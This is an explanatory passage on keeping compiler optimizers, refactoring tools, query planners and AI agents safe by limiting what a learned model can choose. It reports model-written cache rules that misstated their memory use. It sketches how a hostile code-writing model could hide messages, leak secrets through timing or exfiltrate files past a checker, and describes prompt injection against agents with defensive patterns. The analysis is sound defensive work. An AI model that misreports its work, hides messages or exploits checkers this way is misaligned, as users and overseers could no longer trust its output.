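One remedy is to turn off the risky optimizations. Geimer and Maurice disabled a few in each compiler, which eliminated every leak that the compilers had added to constant-time code in their tests. With LLVM, BearSSL ran 3.3% slower on average, and another library slowed down by less than 1%. But they disabled loop unswitching by setting its profitability threshold so low that LLVM never applied it. A learned policy that didn't use the threshold could still apply loop unswitching.

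Compiler developers can also mark operations that must stay constant-time. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) describes a special operation for choosing between two values, which LLVM's optimizations have to preserve.

A more general solution is to require that every option preserve constant-time behaviour as well as meaning. Let *L*(*p*, *u*, *s*) be the sequence of branch decisions and memory addresses when program *p* runs with public input *u* and secret *s*. The program is constant-time if

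*L*(*p*, *u*, *s*<sub>1</sub>) = *L*(*p*, *u*, *s*<sub>2</sub>)

for every public input *u* and every pair of secrets *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub>. Refinement compares the program before and after optimization, whereas this condition compares two runs of the same program. If every option turns constant-time programs into constant-time programs, the induction from the earlier proof works here too. A program that starts out constant-time stays that way whatever the policy chooses.

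A real compiler can meet this standard. Barthe, Blazy and colleagues (2020) proved that a modified version of CompCert preserves constant-time behaviour.

The programmer still has to write constant-time code or use a tool that produces it. *FreeSBee* (Ganz, Knothe and colleagues, 2026) adds a step to CompCert that removes branches on data marked as secret, and relies on the later passes to preserve the result. In a test on a door opener that decrypts radio-style access codes, the standard deviation of the decryption time fell from 78.8 to 19.3 processor cycles. Some leaks remained because the program still looked up table entries at secret positions, which affected the cache. The researchers removed these cache effects by changing the source code to read from every part of the table. With the protection, decryption took about 200,000 cycles in their simplest timing model, compared with 64,000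 to 106,000 before.

The definition of *L* also limits the guarantee, because it doesn't include multiplication instructions that finish early for some values, or instructions that a processor starts before it knows whether it will need them. *Preservation of Speculative Constant-Time by Compilation* (Arranz Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of proof to leaks from the second kind of instruction, but for a small proof-of-concept compiler.

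Adding a requirement can also rule out transformations that compilers depend on. Deng and Namjoshi (2018) defined a stricter form of refinement that prevents new information leaks and showed that several common optimizations satisfy it. Conversion to static single assignment form, which gives a variable a new name each time the program assigns to it, does not satisfy it. If a program overwrites a secret with 0, the zero goes into a new variable, and the old one may still hold the secret. LLVM's IR uses this form, so its developers couldn't simply exclude the conversion, but Deng and Namjoshi developed a method for restoring a program's security after the conversion.

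### Undefined behaviour that a new decision exposes

A program may contain a mistake that has no visible effect until the compiler makes a different choice. Here is a check that is meant to reject sizes that are too large:

```c
int add(int a, int b) { return a + b; }

if (add(len, 100) < len) reject();
```

Suppose `len` is 2,147,483,600, so that adding 100 overflows. As with the earlier function `g`, the result can depend on inlining. If the compiler keeps the call, the sum usually wraps around to −2,147,483,596, which is less than `len`, and the program rejects the input. If the compiler inlines the call, the condition becomes `len + 100 < len`. The compiler can assume that this is never true and delete the check, in which case the program accepts the dangerous size.

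Both results are legal, but the second removes a security check that may have worked for years under the old heuristic. D’Silva and colleagues note that optimizations based on undefined behaviour have created exploitable vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel.

Register allocation can also expose mistakes in a program. If the program reads a variable before giving it a value, it may get whatever an earlier calculation left in a register. Depending on the allocation, that could be 0 or part of a password.

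The compiler's output is correct in these cases, but that doesn't help a user whose program stops working after a model update. The failures look like miscompilations, so engineers may spend a long time looking for a compiler bug. Sanitizers and compiler warnings can find some of the mistakes beforehand. Another solution is to define the behaviour. With the option `-fwrapv`, GCC and Clang treat signed overflow as wrapping around, so the compiler has to keep the check whether or not it inlines `add`. The option prevents some optimizations and doesn't cover other kinds of undefined behaviour.

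### Choices that the language leaves open

Even a program without undefined behaviour can have more than one permitted result. In this example, `n` keeps its value between calls:

```c
int next(void) { static int n = 0; return ++n; }

printf("%d %d\n", next(), next());
```

C doesn't specify which call to `next` happens first, so the program may print `1 2` or `2 1`. If a compiler let a policy choose the order, retraining the policy could change the program's output. In practice, Clang's front end fixes the order before LLVM's optimizations begin, so a learned inliner can't change it. Some languages, including Java, specify the order.

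Many processors can also do a floating-point multiplication and addition in one instruction that rounds only once, and C generally lets compilers use it in place of two separately rounded operations. If *x* and *y* are equal, `x * x - y * y` is exactly 0 when the program rounds both products. The combined instruction leaves one product unrounded, so the result may be a tiny positive or negative number. If it is negative, a program that takes its square root could get "not a number" instead of 0. Programmers who need repeatable results can turn this optimization off.

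Free choices can also carry information, so a policy could in principle hide a message in a program that is otherwise correct.

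## Choosing compared with writing code

A confined policy only makes choices and leaves the compiler to write all the code, but a language model could also write the optimized code itself. In *Large Language Models for Compiler Optimization*, Cummins, Seeker and colleagues (2023) trained a single 7-billion-parameter model to do both. The model was trained to read a function in LLVM's IR and produce a list of passes, the instruction counts before and after those passes, and the optimized code that the passes should yield.

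### One model with two outputs

The training set had a million functions. A search program looked for the best list of passes for each function, compiling it about 37,000 times on average. The model learned to predict the list the search found, and could choose from 122 passes and LLVM's standard optimization levels.

On 100,000 new functions, the model's pass lists gave 3.0% fewer instructions than `-Oz`, without any trial compilations. The search program saved 5.0% but needed 2.5 billion extra compilations. Even on the 526 functions where the model's lists did worse than `-Oz`, LLVM's own passes produced the code.

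The code that the model wrote was less dependable:

| Model-written code | Share of functions |
|---|---|
| Identical to the compiler's output | 68.4% |
| Compiles, but differs from the compiler's output | 21.9% |
| Doesn't compile | 9.7% |

The compiler catches everything in the last row. In one case, the model left out one character when copying a 493-character string. The middle row is harder to judge because some of its functions differ from the compiler's version only in variable names, while others are wrong. One function had to return the lowest 8 bits of 3,718,042,838,174,166,437, which is −91 as a signed number. The model tried to replace the calculation with its result, but got the arithmetic wrong. Another model, trained to imitate single passes, simplified −(−*x*) to 0 instead of *x*.

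People can misjudge such code too. In one example, the model deleted this loop and kept only the last line:

```c
int i = 2;
while (i * i < y) i += 1;
return 2;
```

The compiler may delete the loop even if `y` is the largest possible `int`, because `i * i` then overflows when `i` reaches 46,341, which is undefined behaviour. Cummins and colleagues call the deletion unsafe because, they say, the loop never ends for that value of `y`.

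The researchers couldn't check whether the functions were correct by running them, because many came without test inputs. Even if 99% of the functions in the middle row were correct, a program with 1,000 functions would contain about ten wrong ones.

In use, the model therefore writes only the list of passes, and LLVM runs them. Learning to write the code still helped. A model trained without that task saved 4.15% on a smaller set of functions, compared with 4.95% for the full model.

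### Is a selector inherently safe?

In their January 2026 survey, Zhang and colleagues sort 159 studies by the role of the language model. A selector picks from options the compiler offers. A translator rewrites the program. A generator writes a tool, such as a new compiler pass, that transforms programs. The 2023 model learned to be both a selector and a translator, but the researchers used it only as a selector.

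The survey credits selectors with "inherent safety and control", provided the model produces a valid selection. A network that scores the entries on a masked list always does, but a language model that writes its selection as text may not.

*Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (Merouani, Kara Bernou and Baghdadi, 2025) measured how often this happens. Its system, ComPilot, uses a general-purpose language model to propose ways to speed up a group of loops with nine kinds of transformation, such as tiling and interchange. Simple rules first reject malformed or nonsensical proposals. The compiler Tiramisu then checks whether the rest would violate a dependency between statements, applies the legal ones and times the result. The model receives the outcome and makes another proposal.

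Over 30 rounds per program, the proposals fell into three groups of similar size:

| Outcome | Share of proposals |
|---|---|
| Legal and runnable | 36.1% |
| Illegal, because they violate a dependency | 32.5% |
| Invalid, such as a reference to a loop that doesn't exist | 31.4% |

Nearly 60% of the first proposals were illegal, and the share fell as the model received feedback. For three programs with complicated dependencies, fewer than 5% of proposals could run.

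The model only selected from a list of options, but about a third of its proposals could have changed what the program computes if Tiramisu had not checked them. A valid selection can also be unsafe if the option itself is unsound, as with CompilerGym's `-loweratomic`. Limiting a model to selection is therefore safe only if other code enforces the list and every option on it is sound.

With these checks, a typical run made the programs 2.66 times as fast as the unoptimized originals. It took about nine minutes per program, most of which ComPilot spent compiling and timing the different versions.

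### Moving the guarantee to a checker

Singh, Feng and Saha (2026), in *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization*, let a model write the code and then check it. They studied lazification, which postpones the calculation of a function's argument until the function needs it. Consider this call:

```c
log_message(level, describe(x));
```

If `log_message` uses the description only for serious errors, the program usually calls `describe` unnecessarily. After lazification, `log_message` receives a small piece of code that can compute the description on demand and remember it. This saves time if the function rarely uses the argument and wastes time otherwise.

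Singh and colleagues describe the task as choosing between "transform" and "skip" for each function, but their model reads the function's IR and writes a complete new version, whereas MLGO's inlining model gives a yes-or-no answer. In the survey's terms, their model is a translator. Alive2, a tool for checking LLVM's optimizations, then compares the two versions by turning both into logical formulas. It uses an SMT solver to look for an input on which the new version does something that the old one doesn't allow. This is translation validation, which CompCert also uses for register allocation.

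The guarantee now depends on the checker. Let *V*(*q*, *q*′) be its answer when the model proposes replacing program *q* with *q*′. The checker is sound if

*V*(*q*, *q*′) = yes implies that *q*′ refines *q*.

The earlier proof for confined policies then works with a different action space:

*A*(*q*) = {*q*′ : *V*(*q*, *q*′) = yes}.

Nobody has to list these options in advance, because the checker tests whether each proposal belongs to the set. The model performs the transformation itself, so it isn't a confined policy, but it could be badly trained or hostile without producing a miscompilation.

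#### Failed checks and timeouts

When Alive2 rejects a proposal or the code doesn't compile, the system returns the error messages to the model, which writes a new version. This happened with 19 programs in the test set. Seventeen had only syntax errors, and two also had errors in meaning. All 19 passed after two to nine attempts.

An SMT solver may also run out of time without an answer, and Singh and colleagues don't say what their system does then. Keeping the original function is safe and loses only the optimization. If the compiler treated a timeout as approval, it could no longer guarantee that the new code behaves like the original.

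Alive2 often times out on difficult code. In *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested it on 30 correct transformations without loops, and it timed out on 10. For code with loops, Alive2 checks only a fixed number of iterations, so it can miss an error that first appears in a later one. Its approval is therefore a weaker guarantee than approval from CompCert's checker, which has been proved correct. Lazification is also difficult to check because it changes a function and its callers together, while Alive2 compares one function with its replacement. Singh and colleagues don't explain how their check covers such a change.

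They report that no accepted program changed in meaning. But they used Alive2 both to filter the programs and to check the accepted ones, so any errors that Alive2 can't detect would not appear in this result.

A model can also write the proof. Liao and colleagues built Trivet, in which a language model tries to prove a transformation correct and, in parallel, searches for an input that shows it is incorrect. Lean, a proof checker similar to Coq, accepts or rejects each attempt. Trivet proved all 74 correct transformations in their test and refuted 73 of the 74 incorrect ones, leaving one undecided. A bad proof only wastes time, but engineers still have to trust Lean and the mathematical description of LLVM's IR.

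#### The cost of writing the code

The model learned from the output of Wyvern, a conventional optimizer that already performs lazification. On the test programs, the model's code ran in 0.218 seconds on average, compared with 0.110 for Wyvern's. It was faster on 9.8% of programs, and its program files were 9.5% smaller on average. The model usually lazified fewer functions than Wyvern did.

A selector that only answered "transform" or "skip" and left the rewriting to Wyvern might have suited this task better, because it couldn't have made syntax errors. All the model's examples came from Wyvern, so it had little opportunity to learn anything that Wyvern can't do. Having the model write the code would be more worthwhile for a transformation that no existing tool performs.

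### Writing a rule once

A model can write a rule that the compiler applies to every program, rather than rewrite each program separately. This approach suits peephole optimizations, which replace a few instructions with more efficient ones. LLVM's main pass for them, InstCombine, contains more than 50,000 lines of C++.

New rules often start from a single example. Here, & keeps the bits that two numbers have in common, and ⊕ keeps the bits in which they differ:

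((*x* ⊕ 173) & 94) ⊕ 57 = (*x* & 94) ⊕ 53.

The right side needs one operation fewer. To see why the two sides are equal, apply & 94 to both *x* and 173. Since 173 & 94 = 12 and 12 ⊕ 57 = 53, the constants combine into one. The same reasoning gives a rule for any constants:

((*x* ⊕ *C*<sub>1</sub>) & *C*<sub>2</sub>) ⊕ *C*<sub>3</sub> → (*x* & *C*<sub>2</sub>) ⊕ *C*<sub>4</sub>, where *C*<sub>4</sub> = (*C*<sub>1</sub> & *C*<sub>2</sub>) ⊕ *C*<sub>3</sub>.

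Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations*, built LPG, which uses a language model for this step. The model proposes a broader rule, Alive2 checks it, and another tool estimates whether it saves time. LPG generalized 90 of 102 examples. It generalized 74 of the 81 integer-only examples, while Hydra, an earlier tool that searches systematically, generalized 35. LPG also generalized an example that one of LLVM's maintainers had been unable to generalize, and the maintainer agreed that the new rule was correct.

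Engineers can check a rule before they release the compiler, so a slow check doesn't delay anyone's compilation. But Alive2 can only check a rule for particular integer sizes, such as 32 bits, even if the rule is meant for every size. Trivet can prove some rules for all sizes at once.

#### From a correct rule to correct code

Someone also has to add the rule to the compiler. In *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave this job to coding agents, language models that can edit files and run tests. Each of the 19 tasks came from a request for a new InstCombine optimization that a person later implemented. The researchers altered the developers' test cases to create about 18,700 more, and used Alive2 to check how each agent's version of the compiler transformed them.

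| Model | Runs with no incorrect or slower code in the tests | Tasks with an incorrect transformation in at least one of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 68% | 0 of 19 |
| GPT 5.4 | 63% | 5 of 19 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 54% | 7 of 19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47% | 4 of 19 |

The human-written versions had no incorrect transformations, although some made the code slower. Newer models may do better than those tested. The results exclude every test in which Alive2 couldn't determine whether the transformation was correct.

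A rewrite rule can be wrong because it omits a condition. For example, LLVM can replace an unsigned comparison with a signed one if a flag indicates that both numbers have the same sign. A rule that doesn't check for the flag gives the wrong result for −1 and 1, because an unsigned comparison treats −1 as a very large number. Such a rule can miscompile code for everyone who uses the compiler, whereas a bad inlining decision only makes one program slower or larger.

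A correct rule can also make the compiler run forever. In one task, an agent's rule turned (*y* + *a*) + 8148 into *y* + (*a* + 8148), and an existing rule reversed the change. Both rules preserve the result, so checking each one on its own would not reveal the problem. Xu and colleagues note that InstCombine limits the number of main rounds but not the work within a round, so two such rules can hang the compiler. The termination premise must therefore cover all the rules together.

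### Writing the heuristic

A model can also write the policy as ordinary code, as Google's Magellan does in C++ for inlining. The resulting rules only recommend whether to inline a call, so they appear to be as confined as MLGO's network, but that depends on what the model may edit and what its code can access.

In the code that Chen and colleagues published for optimizing speed, a fixed function rejects calls that LLVM can't inline and calls from a function to itself before running the model's code. In their code for optimizing size, the model was allowed to rewrite that outer function too, and its version omits these checks. That version recommends inlining almost any function with fewer than ten instructions, so it would recommend inlining the small recursive function `count` into itself.

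This doesn't necessarily lead to wrong programs, because LLVM's inlining code itself blocks the inlining of some calls and separately guards against endless recursion. Both sets of published rules also read the program without changing it. But C++ code in the compiler can accidentally overwrite memory or loop forever, whereas a small network with fixed weights always finishes its calculation.

#### A language that keeps the heuristic confined

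In *Vulcan*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) show what can go wrong when a model has this much freedom. They asked language models to write rules for a cache, a store of recently used data that must discard something when it is full. In one search, several of the rules, including the best one, reported using 16 bytes of bookkeeping per object but used up to 40, so the cache held more than its limit and seemed to perform better than it did. In a separate test, a coding agent wrote ten sets of rules. Four changed counters that they were only supposed to read, and one tried to release the same memory twice, a serious error that the tests missed.

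Vulcan prevents such errors by having the model write only a function that turns statistics into a score. Trusted code collects the statistics. The model writes the function in Anvil, a small language without pointers, arrays, recursion or unlimited loops. Any valid Anvil program therefore leaves other memory alone and eventually finishes, as long as the functions that supply the statistics do too.

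The restriction doesn't have to hurt performance. When scheduling jobs on cheap cloud servers that may disappear at any time, Vulcan saved 1.7 times as much as an unrestricted search with the same number of attempts. But the interface has to give the model enough information and options. When the model could only pick from eight objects that an old cache rule had shortlisted, it barely improved on that rule.

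Magellan's results show a similar trade-off. After a day and a half of searching, rules that received 38 numbers about each call made a program 4.27% smaller than LLVM's own heuristic did. Rules that could examine the whole program made it 5.23% smaller. Engineers could accept the smaller reduction and write the rules for the 38 numbers in a language like Anvil. The policy would then be confined, so nobody would have to review each new set of rules for safety, but engineers would still have to trust that language's compiler.

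### Reach, cost and trust

A selector can't use a transformation that nobody has implemented. Until someone adds the rule for ⊕ and & to a compiler, a model may have no sequence of passes that produces the shorter code. ComPilot, for example, barely sped up `cholesky`, a standard matrix calculation, and Merouani and colleagues suspect that its nine transformations weren't enough. The conventional optimizer Pluto, which can restructure loops in more ways, did better on that program.

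A model that writes code can make more kinds of changes than one that chooses among a compiler's existing transformations, but checking its output limits it to changes the checker can verify. For example, it might replace a slow sorting algorithm with a fast one, but a tool that examines only a few iterations of each loop couldn't establish that the two always produce the same result. Models can also write new transformation rules, and once engineers prove a rule correct and add it to the compiler, the models that choose among transformations can use it too.

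| Design | What has to be right | Cost per compilation | Main failure | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting | legality checks and transformations | about 1% more time for MLGO's inliner, minutes for ComPilot | slow or large programs | combinations of existing transformations |
| Writing code with a check | the checker | a model run and a check for each piece of code | rejected code and timeouts | whatever the checker can verify |
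| Writing code without a check | the model | a model run for each piece of code | wrong programs without warning | anything the model can write |
| Writing rules | the check on each rule and the code that applies it | very little | wrong code or an endless loop for many users | new transformations, usually small |
| Writing heuristics | the same as for selecting, plus the heuristic's code unless its language is restricted | very little | slow or large programs, or crashes | the same as for selecting |

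Selecting can be slow. The 2023 model took about a hundred times as long to write a list of passes as LLVM took to run it. In the lazification experiment, each Alive2 check took 2.46 milliseconds, so generating the code probably took far longer than checking it.

Refinement doesn't restrict running time, so a hostile model that writes code could make a cryptographic function branch on a secret bit, which can leak the bit through timing, and a checker like Alive2 would accept the change. A hostile selector could cause such a leak only if one of the compiler's own passes produces it.

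Undefined behaviour gives a hostile model that writes code even more freedom. A selector can at worst make the compiler delete the earlier check for dangerous sizes, `if (add(len, 100) < len) reject();`. A model that writes code could replace the check with instructions that send the user's files to a stranger whenever the sum overflows. Because overflow is undefined in the original program, the new program would still refine it, and a correct checker would have to accept the change.

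## Whether the design carries over to other AI tools for building software

A confined policy can be badly trained, or even hostile, without making a compiler produce a wrong program. The same assurance would be useful for AI tools that edit source code, query databases or carry out tasks for a programmer. The attraction is that safety would depend on what the model can choose, so nobody would have to establish that the model itself is trustworthy. Outside compilers, this argument needs five premises:

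1. **Reference.** Something already exists whose meaning the tool has to keep, as the source program does for a compiler.
2. **Coverage.** A fixed set of actions is enough for most of the useful work.
3. **Soundness.** Every action keeps that meaning wherever the tool offers it.
4. **Selection.** The model can't affect the result in any other way.
5. **Bounded harm.** Whatever the definition of "meaning" leaves out, such as running time, is harmless or has a limit.

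Soundness and selection come from the earlier proof, which also requires the process to end. Compiler engineers rarely have to think about reference and coverage, because every compilation starts from a source program and the existing optimizations already do useful work.

### Refactoring with a language model

Refactoring means changing a program's structure without changing what it does, usually to make the code easier to read and maintain. The new version is correct if it behaves as the existing program does. Most development environments include a refactoring engine, conventional code that checks whether a change is possible and then makes it throughout the project. The programmer still has to decide which changes are worth making, and a language model can help.

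Pomian, Bellur and colleagues (2024), in *Together We Go Further*, built EM-Assist, which suggests how to split up long methods (a method is a function that belongs to a class). It works like this:

1. A language model reads the method and proposes groups of lines to move into a new method, with a name for each.
2. The development environment IntelliJ IDEA checks each proposal. It rejects one that starts inside a loop and ends outside it, for example, or one that would have to return two values, because a Java method can return only one.
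3. EM-Assist drops pointless proposals, such as moving a single line or the whole method, and ranks the others.
4. The programmer picks one, and IntelliJ makes the change.

The test covered 1,752 cases in which open-source developers had split up a method. GPT-3.5 made an average of 27 proposals per method, of which 57.4% were invalid and another 18.9% were pointless. After filtering, one of the top five proposals matched the developers' own change in 53.4% of cases, compared with 39.4% for the best earlier tool.

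A successor, MM-Assist, suggests methods that belong in a different class. Batole, Bellur and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs, IDEs, and Semantic Embeddings for Automated Move Method Refactoring*, first asked GPT-4o for such suggestions without any checks:

| Outcome | Suggestions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The new class doesn't exist | 793 | 39.3% |
| The method can't move to that class | 443 | 22.0% |
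| The move would require other changes too | 371 | 18.4% |
| Valid | 409 | 20.3% |

MM-Assist uses IntelliJ to find the classes a method could move to, and the model then ranks them. This resembles the mask in register allocation. EM-Assist instead checks the model's proposals after it makes them. Newer models probably make fewer invalid suggestions, but an invalid suggestion only wastes time as long as the refactoring engine catches it.

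#### Good and bad names

The most recent tool in this line, CoRenameAgent, renames related parts of a program together. *Propagating Developer Intent through Agentic Coordinated Refactoring* (Bellur, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Apache Flink, a data-processing system whose developers changed "join hint" to "query hint" in 24 names across 39 files. The programmer makes the first change, and the model looks for others that follow the same idea. The model may not edit code itself and can only trigger a rename in IntelliJ after the programmer approves.

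The researchers adopted this rule because, when they let GPT-4o mini edit files directly, between 45% and 92% of the files it changed in each project no longer compiled.

The rule has one exception. IntelliJ's rename operation doesn't update comments, so CoRenameAgent has a second tool that replaces text in them. The Java compiler ignores comments, so this doesn't change what the program does. But the second tool lets the model write its own text, and a wrong comment can mislead the next person who works on the code.

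Names can mislead people too. Suppose a hostile model swaps two names throughout a program:

```java
total = price - discount;     /* before */
total = discount - price;     /* after */
```

The program still computes the same total, because the variable that held the price is now called `discount` everywhere. But an engineer who later adds a line that uses `price` will probably get the wrong number. Bad names hardly matter in a compiler's output, which few people read, but readability is the purpose of refactoring, and behavioural equivalence doesn't guarantee it.

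CoRenameAgent relies on the programmer to reject bad names. On a set of recent projects, 45% of its suggested renames matched ones the developers had made, and it found 53% of the developers' renames. OpenAI's coding agent Codex found 73%, but only 28% of its renames matched. In a week-long study, 20 programmers accepted 91% of CoRenameAgent's suggestions. The acceptance rate is probably higher than the 45% match rate partly because a rename can be reasonable even if the original developers didn't make it.

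The reference can also be too small, because a rename that is safe for one project can break programs outside it. IntelliJ can update every call in the project, but not those in programs it doesn't have. Flink's developers left the public method `getAllJoinHints` unchanged because outside programs may call it by that name.

#### Bugs in refactoring engines

Refactoring engines have many known bugs, so correct execution is less certain than Bellur and colleagues suggest when they treat it as guaranteed by IntelliJ. In *An Empirical Study of Refactoring Engine Bugs*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 518 bugs in IntelliJ and two other Java environments, Eclipse and NetBeans. In 242 cases, the refactored program didn't compile, which a programmer would notice immediately. In another 66, it compiled but behaved differently from the original.

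Refactorings that extract code, as EM-Assist does, accounted for 149 of the bugs, more than any other kind. Those that move code, as MM-Assist does, came third with 80. These are counts of bug reports, not failure rates, so they may partly reflect how often people use each refactoring.

Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, describe one of IntelliJ's bugs. Here `x` is an empty array and `c` is false, so the original program prints "ok":

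```java
if (c) System.out.println(x[0]);
else   System.out.println("ok");
```

With one of its options turned on, IntelliJ moved this code into a new method `g` and replaced it with a call:

```java
g(c, x[0]);
```

Java evaluates the arguments before it starts the method, so the program now reads `x[0]` before it tests `c`, and crashes because the array has no elements. This is the same kind of mistake as moving a division ahead of the test for a zero divisor. IntelliJ's developers didn't understand the problem from the first bug report.

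Refactoring engines for Python have a harder task because much of a Python program's behaviour is determined only when it runs. In *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models*, Oliveira, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check 217 refactorings by the tool Rope for changes in behaviour. They found 13 distinct bugs, and Rope's developers accepted 12 of them.

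In one of these, a class had its own `extend` method, which converted each piece of text to a special type before adding it to a list. Rope was supposed to replace calls to this method with its body and then delete it. It deleted the method but left a call in place, and gave no warning. That call then ran Python's built-in `extend`, which adds the text without converting it.

Even so, an imperfect engine may be much safer than a model that rewrites the code itself. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (2026) reports that 19 to 35% of language models' refactorings changed the program's behaviour, depending on the model. The programs' existing tests missed about 21% of these. If that share was similar for every model, between 4 and 7 of every 100 refactorings were wrong but still passed the tests.

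#### Tools that bypass the engine

The selection premise fails if the model can change the code in another way. Since 2025, IntelliJ has let outside agents use its functions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. *Codex CLI + JetBrains MCP Server* (Vaughan, 2026) lists a tool that renames something throughout a project, much as CoRenameAgent does. But according to JetBrains' *MCP Server* documentation, agents can also create and overwrite files and run database and terminal commands. An optional "brave mode" lets them run terminal commands without asking the user.

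An agent with all these tools isn't confined to semantics-preserving changes, however safe the rename tool is. If a rename fails because IntelliJ finds a conflict, the agent can overwrite the file instead. Users can turn off individual tools in IntelliJ's settings, but an agent such as Codex can also edit files and run commands without IntelliJ. To confine it, they would have to remove that access too.

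### Databases that choose how to run a query

A database query describes which data the user wants and leaves the database to work out how to find it. This one asks for each order's total and the name of the customer who placed it:

```sql
SELECT c.name, o.total
FROM customers c JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.id;
```

Suppose there are 10,000 customers and a million orders. The database can build a lookup table of customers and then go through the orders once, handling about 1.01 million rows in total. It can also compare every customer with every order, which takes

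10,000 × 1,000,000 = 10,000,000,000

comparisons. If it handles 10 million rows or comparisons per second, the first plan takes about a tenth of a second and the second about 17 minutes. Both return the same rows.

The query optimizer is the part of a database that picks the plan. Users can influence it with hints, which *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of LLMs for Query Optimization* (2024) describes as optional instructions, for example to use a particular method for combining tables. *Bao* (2020) presents a system in which a learned model chooses the hints. The ordinary optimizer produces a plan under each available set of hints, a neural network estimates how long each plan would take, and the system runs the most promising one.

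This case fits the first four premises well. The query is the reference, every plan should return a correct result for it, and the model can only pick from the sets of hints. As with compiled programs, there are small exceptions. A query for any ten customers, for example, can return different customers under different plans, all of them correct. The guarantee also depends on the database carrying out every plan correctly.

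The remaining problem is the fifth premise, because the wrong hints can make a query extremely slow. Bao's developers tested this by adding a set of hints that made the database compare every row with every other row, as in the 17-minute plan. Bao learned to avoid these hints after very few attempts because its network takes the plan itself as input and could recognize similar plans, but it had to run some bad plans first.

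Microsoft took more precautions with a similar system that it uses in production. *Deploying a Steered Query Optimizer in Production at Microsoft* (2022) explains that the system tests changes before applying them. The largest increase in a job's computing time over the default settings was 15%, compared with 100% in earlier experiments that changed the optimizer's rules at random without testing. However, the tests focused on computing time, and some jobs took up to about 45% longer to finish.

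According to *HERO* (2024), Microsoft's system also changes only one hint at a time, which reduces the risk of a slow plan but limits the possible gains.

A database can set a firmer limit by cancelling a slow plan. Suppose the default plan takes *D* seconds, and the database gives the model's plan *L* seconds before it gives up and runs the default. The user then waits at most

*L* + *D*

seconds. If *L* equals *D*, even the worst model can only double the time. Developers don't know *D* exactly in advance, but for a query that runs every day they can use earlier measurements. This works because a query that only reads data changes nothing, so the database can abandon it and start again.

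### Agents that choose from a list of actions

Many AI agents take irreversible actions. They also read documents from strangers, which makes them vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text they read. For example, a comment in a downloaded software package could contain instructions for a coding agent to upload the user's passwords.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to design agents that resist such attacks. The action-selector pattern is the closest to a confined policy. The model reads the user's request and picks from a fixed list of actions. Conventional code carries out the action, and the result never goes back to the model. For example, a shop's customer-service agent could link customers to their latest order or to the page for changing a password.

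In the action-selector pattern, instructions hidden in a document can't influence the model because it never sees the document. This guarantee is weaker than the one a confined policy provides. An attacker could write a program that leads MLGO's model to make the worst possible inlining decisions, and the compiled program would still be correct, because every inlining option preserves the program's behavior. An action selector can cause harm even when nobody attacks it. If its list includes cancelling an order, and the model picks that when a customer asks where a parcel is, the customer loses the order.

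The pattern also makes agents less useful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that sorts a user's files, for example by moving all tax documents to one folder. If the model can't read the files, it can't judge which ones are about tax. Developers would have to write a command for each kind of request in advance, and the assistant would lose most of the advantage of using a language model.

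The researchers don't suggest the action-selector pattern for coding agents. In the safest design they consider, a second model with no tools reads outside documentation and converts it into a strictly formatted list of functions. They suggest limits, such as 30 characters for a function's name, to leave little room for hidden instructions. But the main agent then can't read explanations or example code, which are often what a programmer needs most.

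#### Why sending an email has no equivalent

Suppose a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to the user's boss. In another of the patterns, the agent commits to a plan before it reads any outside data:

```text
1. read today's calendar
2. email the result to the boss's address
```

A malicious calendar entry can't add a third step or change the recipient, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that it can still change the email's contents.

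A list of permitted actions doesn't solve this problem, because "send an email" covers a huge number of actions, one for each possible message. Developers could allow only a few fixed messages with blanks for times and dates. People could then check every message in advance, but the agent could no longer write an ordinary reply.

Even with fixed messages, the soundness premise doesn't apply. An email is supposed to change what the recipient knows, so there is no earlier version it should be equivalent to. Whether it is right depends on what the user wanted and who receives it. The same schedule may be helpful if sent to the boss but a serious leak if sent to a competitor.

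A series of permitted actions can also do harm, whereas a series of sound compiler passes is sound as a whole. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that may only search for files and move them. An injected instruction could make it find confidential files and move them to a public network drive. Each action is usually harmless, so to prevent the leak, developers need a rule about the combination, such as one that keeps confidential files out of public folders.

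### A coding agent asked for a new feature

Programmers often ask coding agents for something the program doesn't do yet. Suppose an online shop calculates prices like this:

```java
double price(Customer c, Cart cart) { return cart.total(); }
```

The owner asks an agent to give returning customers 10% off. The old program charges every customer full price, so any program that refines it must do the same. The reference premise therefore fails for returning customers, and a checker that compared the new program with the old one would reject every correct version of the feature.

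The request also leaves open whether the discount applies to delivery costs and whether a customer whose only earlier order was refunded counts as returning. Conventional code can't list the legal answers, because they depend on what the owner wants.

Giving the agent a fixed set of editing actions wouldn't help. The developers could let it insert a statement, call an existing function or add a condition, and have conventional code keep the program well formed. But if the agent had enough actions to write any feature, it could also write any bug, so the design would satisfy the coverage premise without being sound.

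#### What the old program still fixes

The old program remains a reference for everything the new feature shouldn't affect. If *N* is the set of inputs that involve returning customers, the new program should satisfy

*B*(new, *x*) ⊆ *B*(old, *x*) for every *x* outside *N*.

Developers can build this into the code:

```java
double price(Customer c, Cart cart) {
    if (!isReturning(c)) return oldPrice(c, cart);
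    return newPrice(c, cart);    /* the agent writes only this method */
}
```

If `newPrice` can't change any other data, first-time customers pay the same as before, whatever the agent writes. But a person has to write `isReturning`, because otherwise the agent would decide which customers the old rules still apply to, and it could put every customer in *N*. Many features also affect several parts of a program at once, which makes this kind of separation difficult.

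How much the old program settles depends on the task:

| Task | What the old program settles |
|---|---|
| Refactor or speed up the code | what the new code should do |
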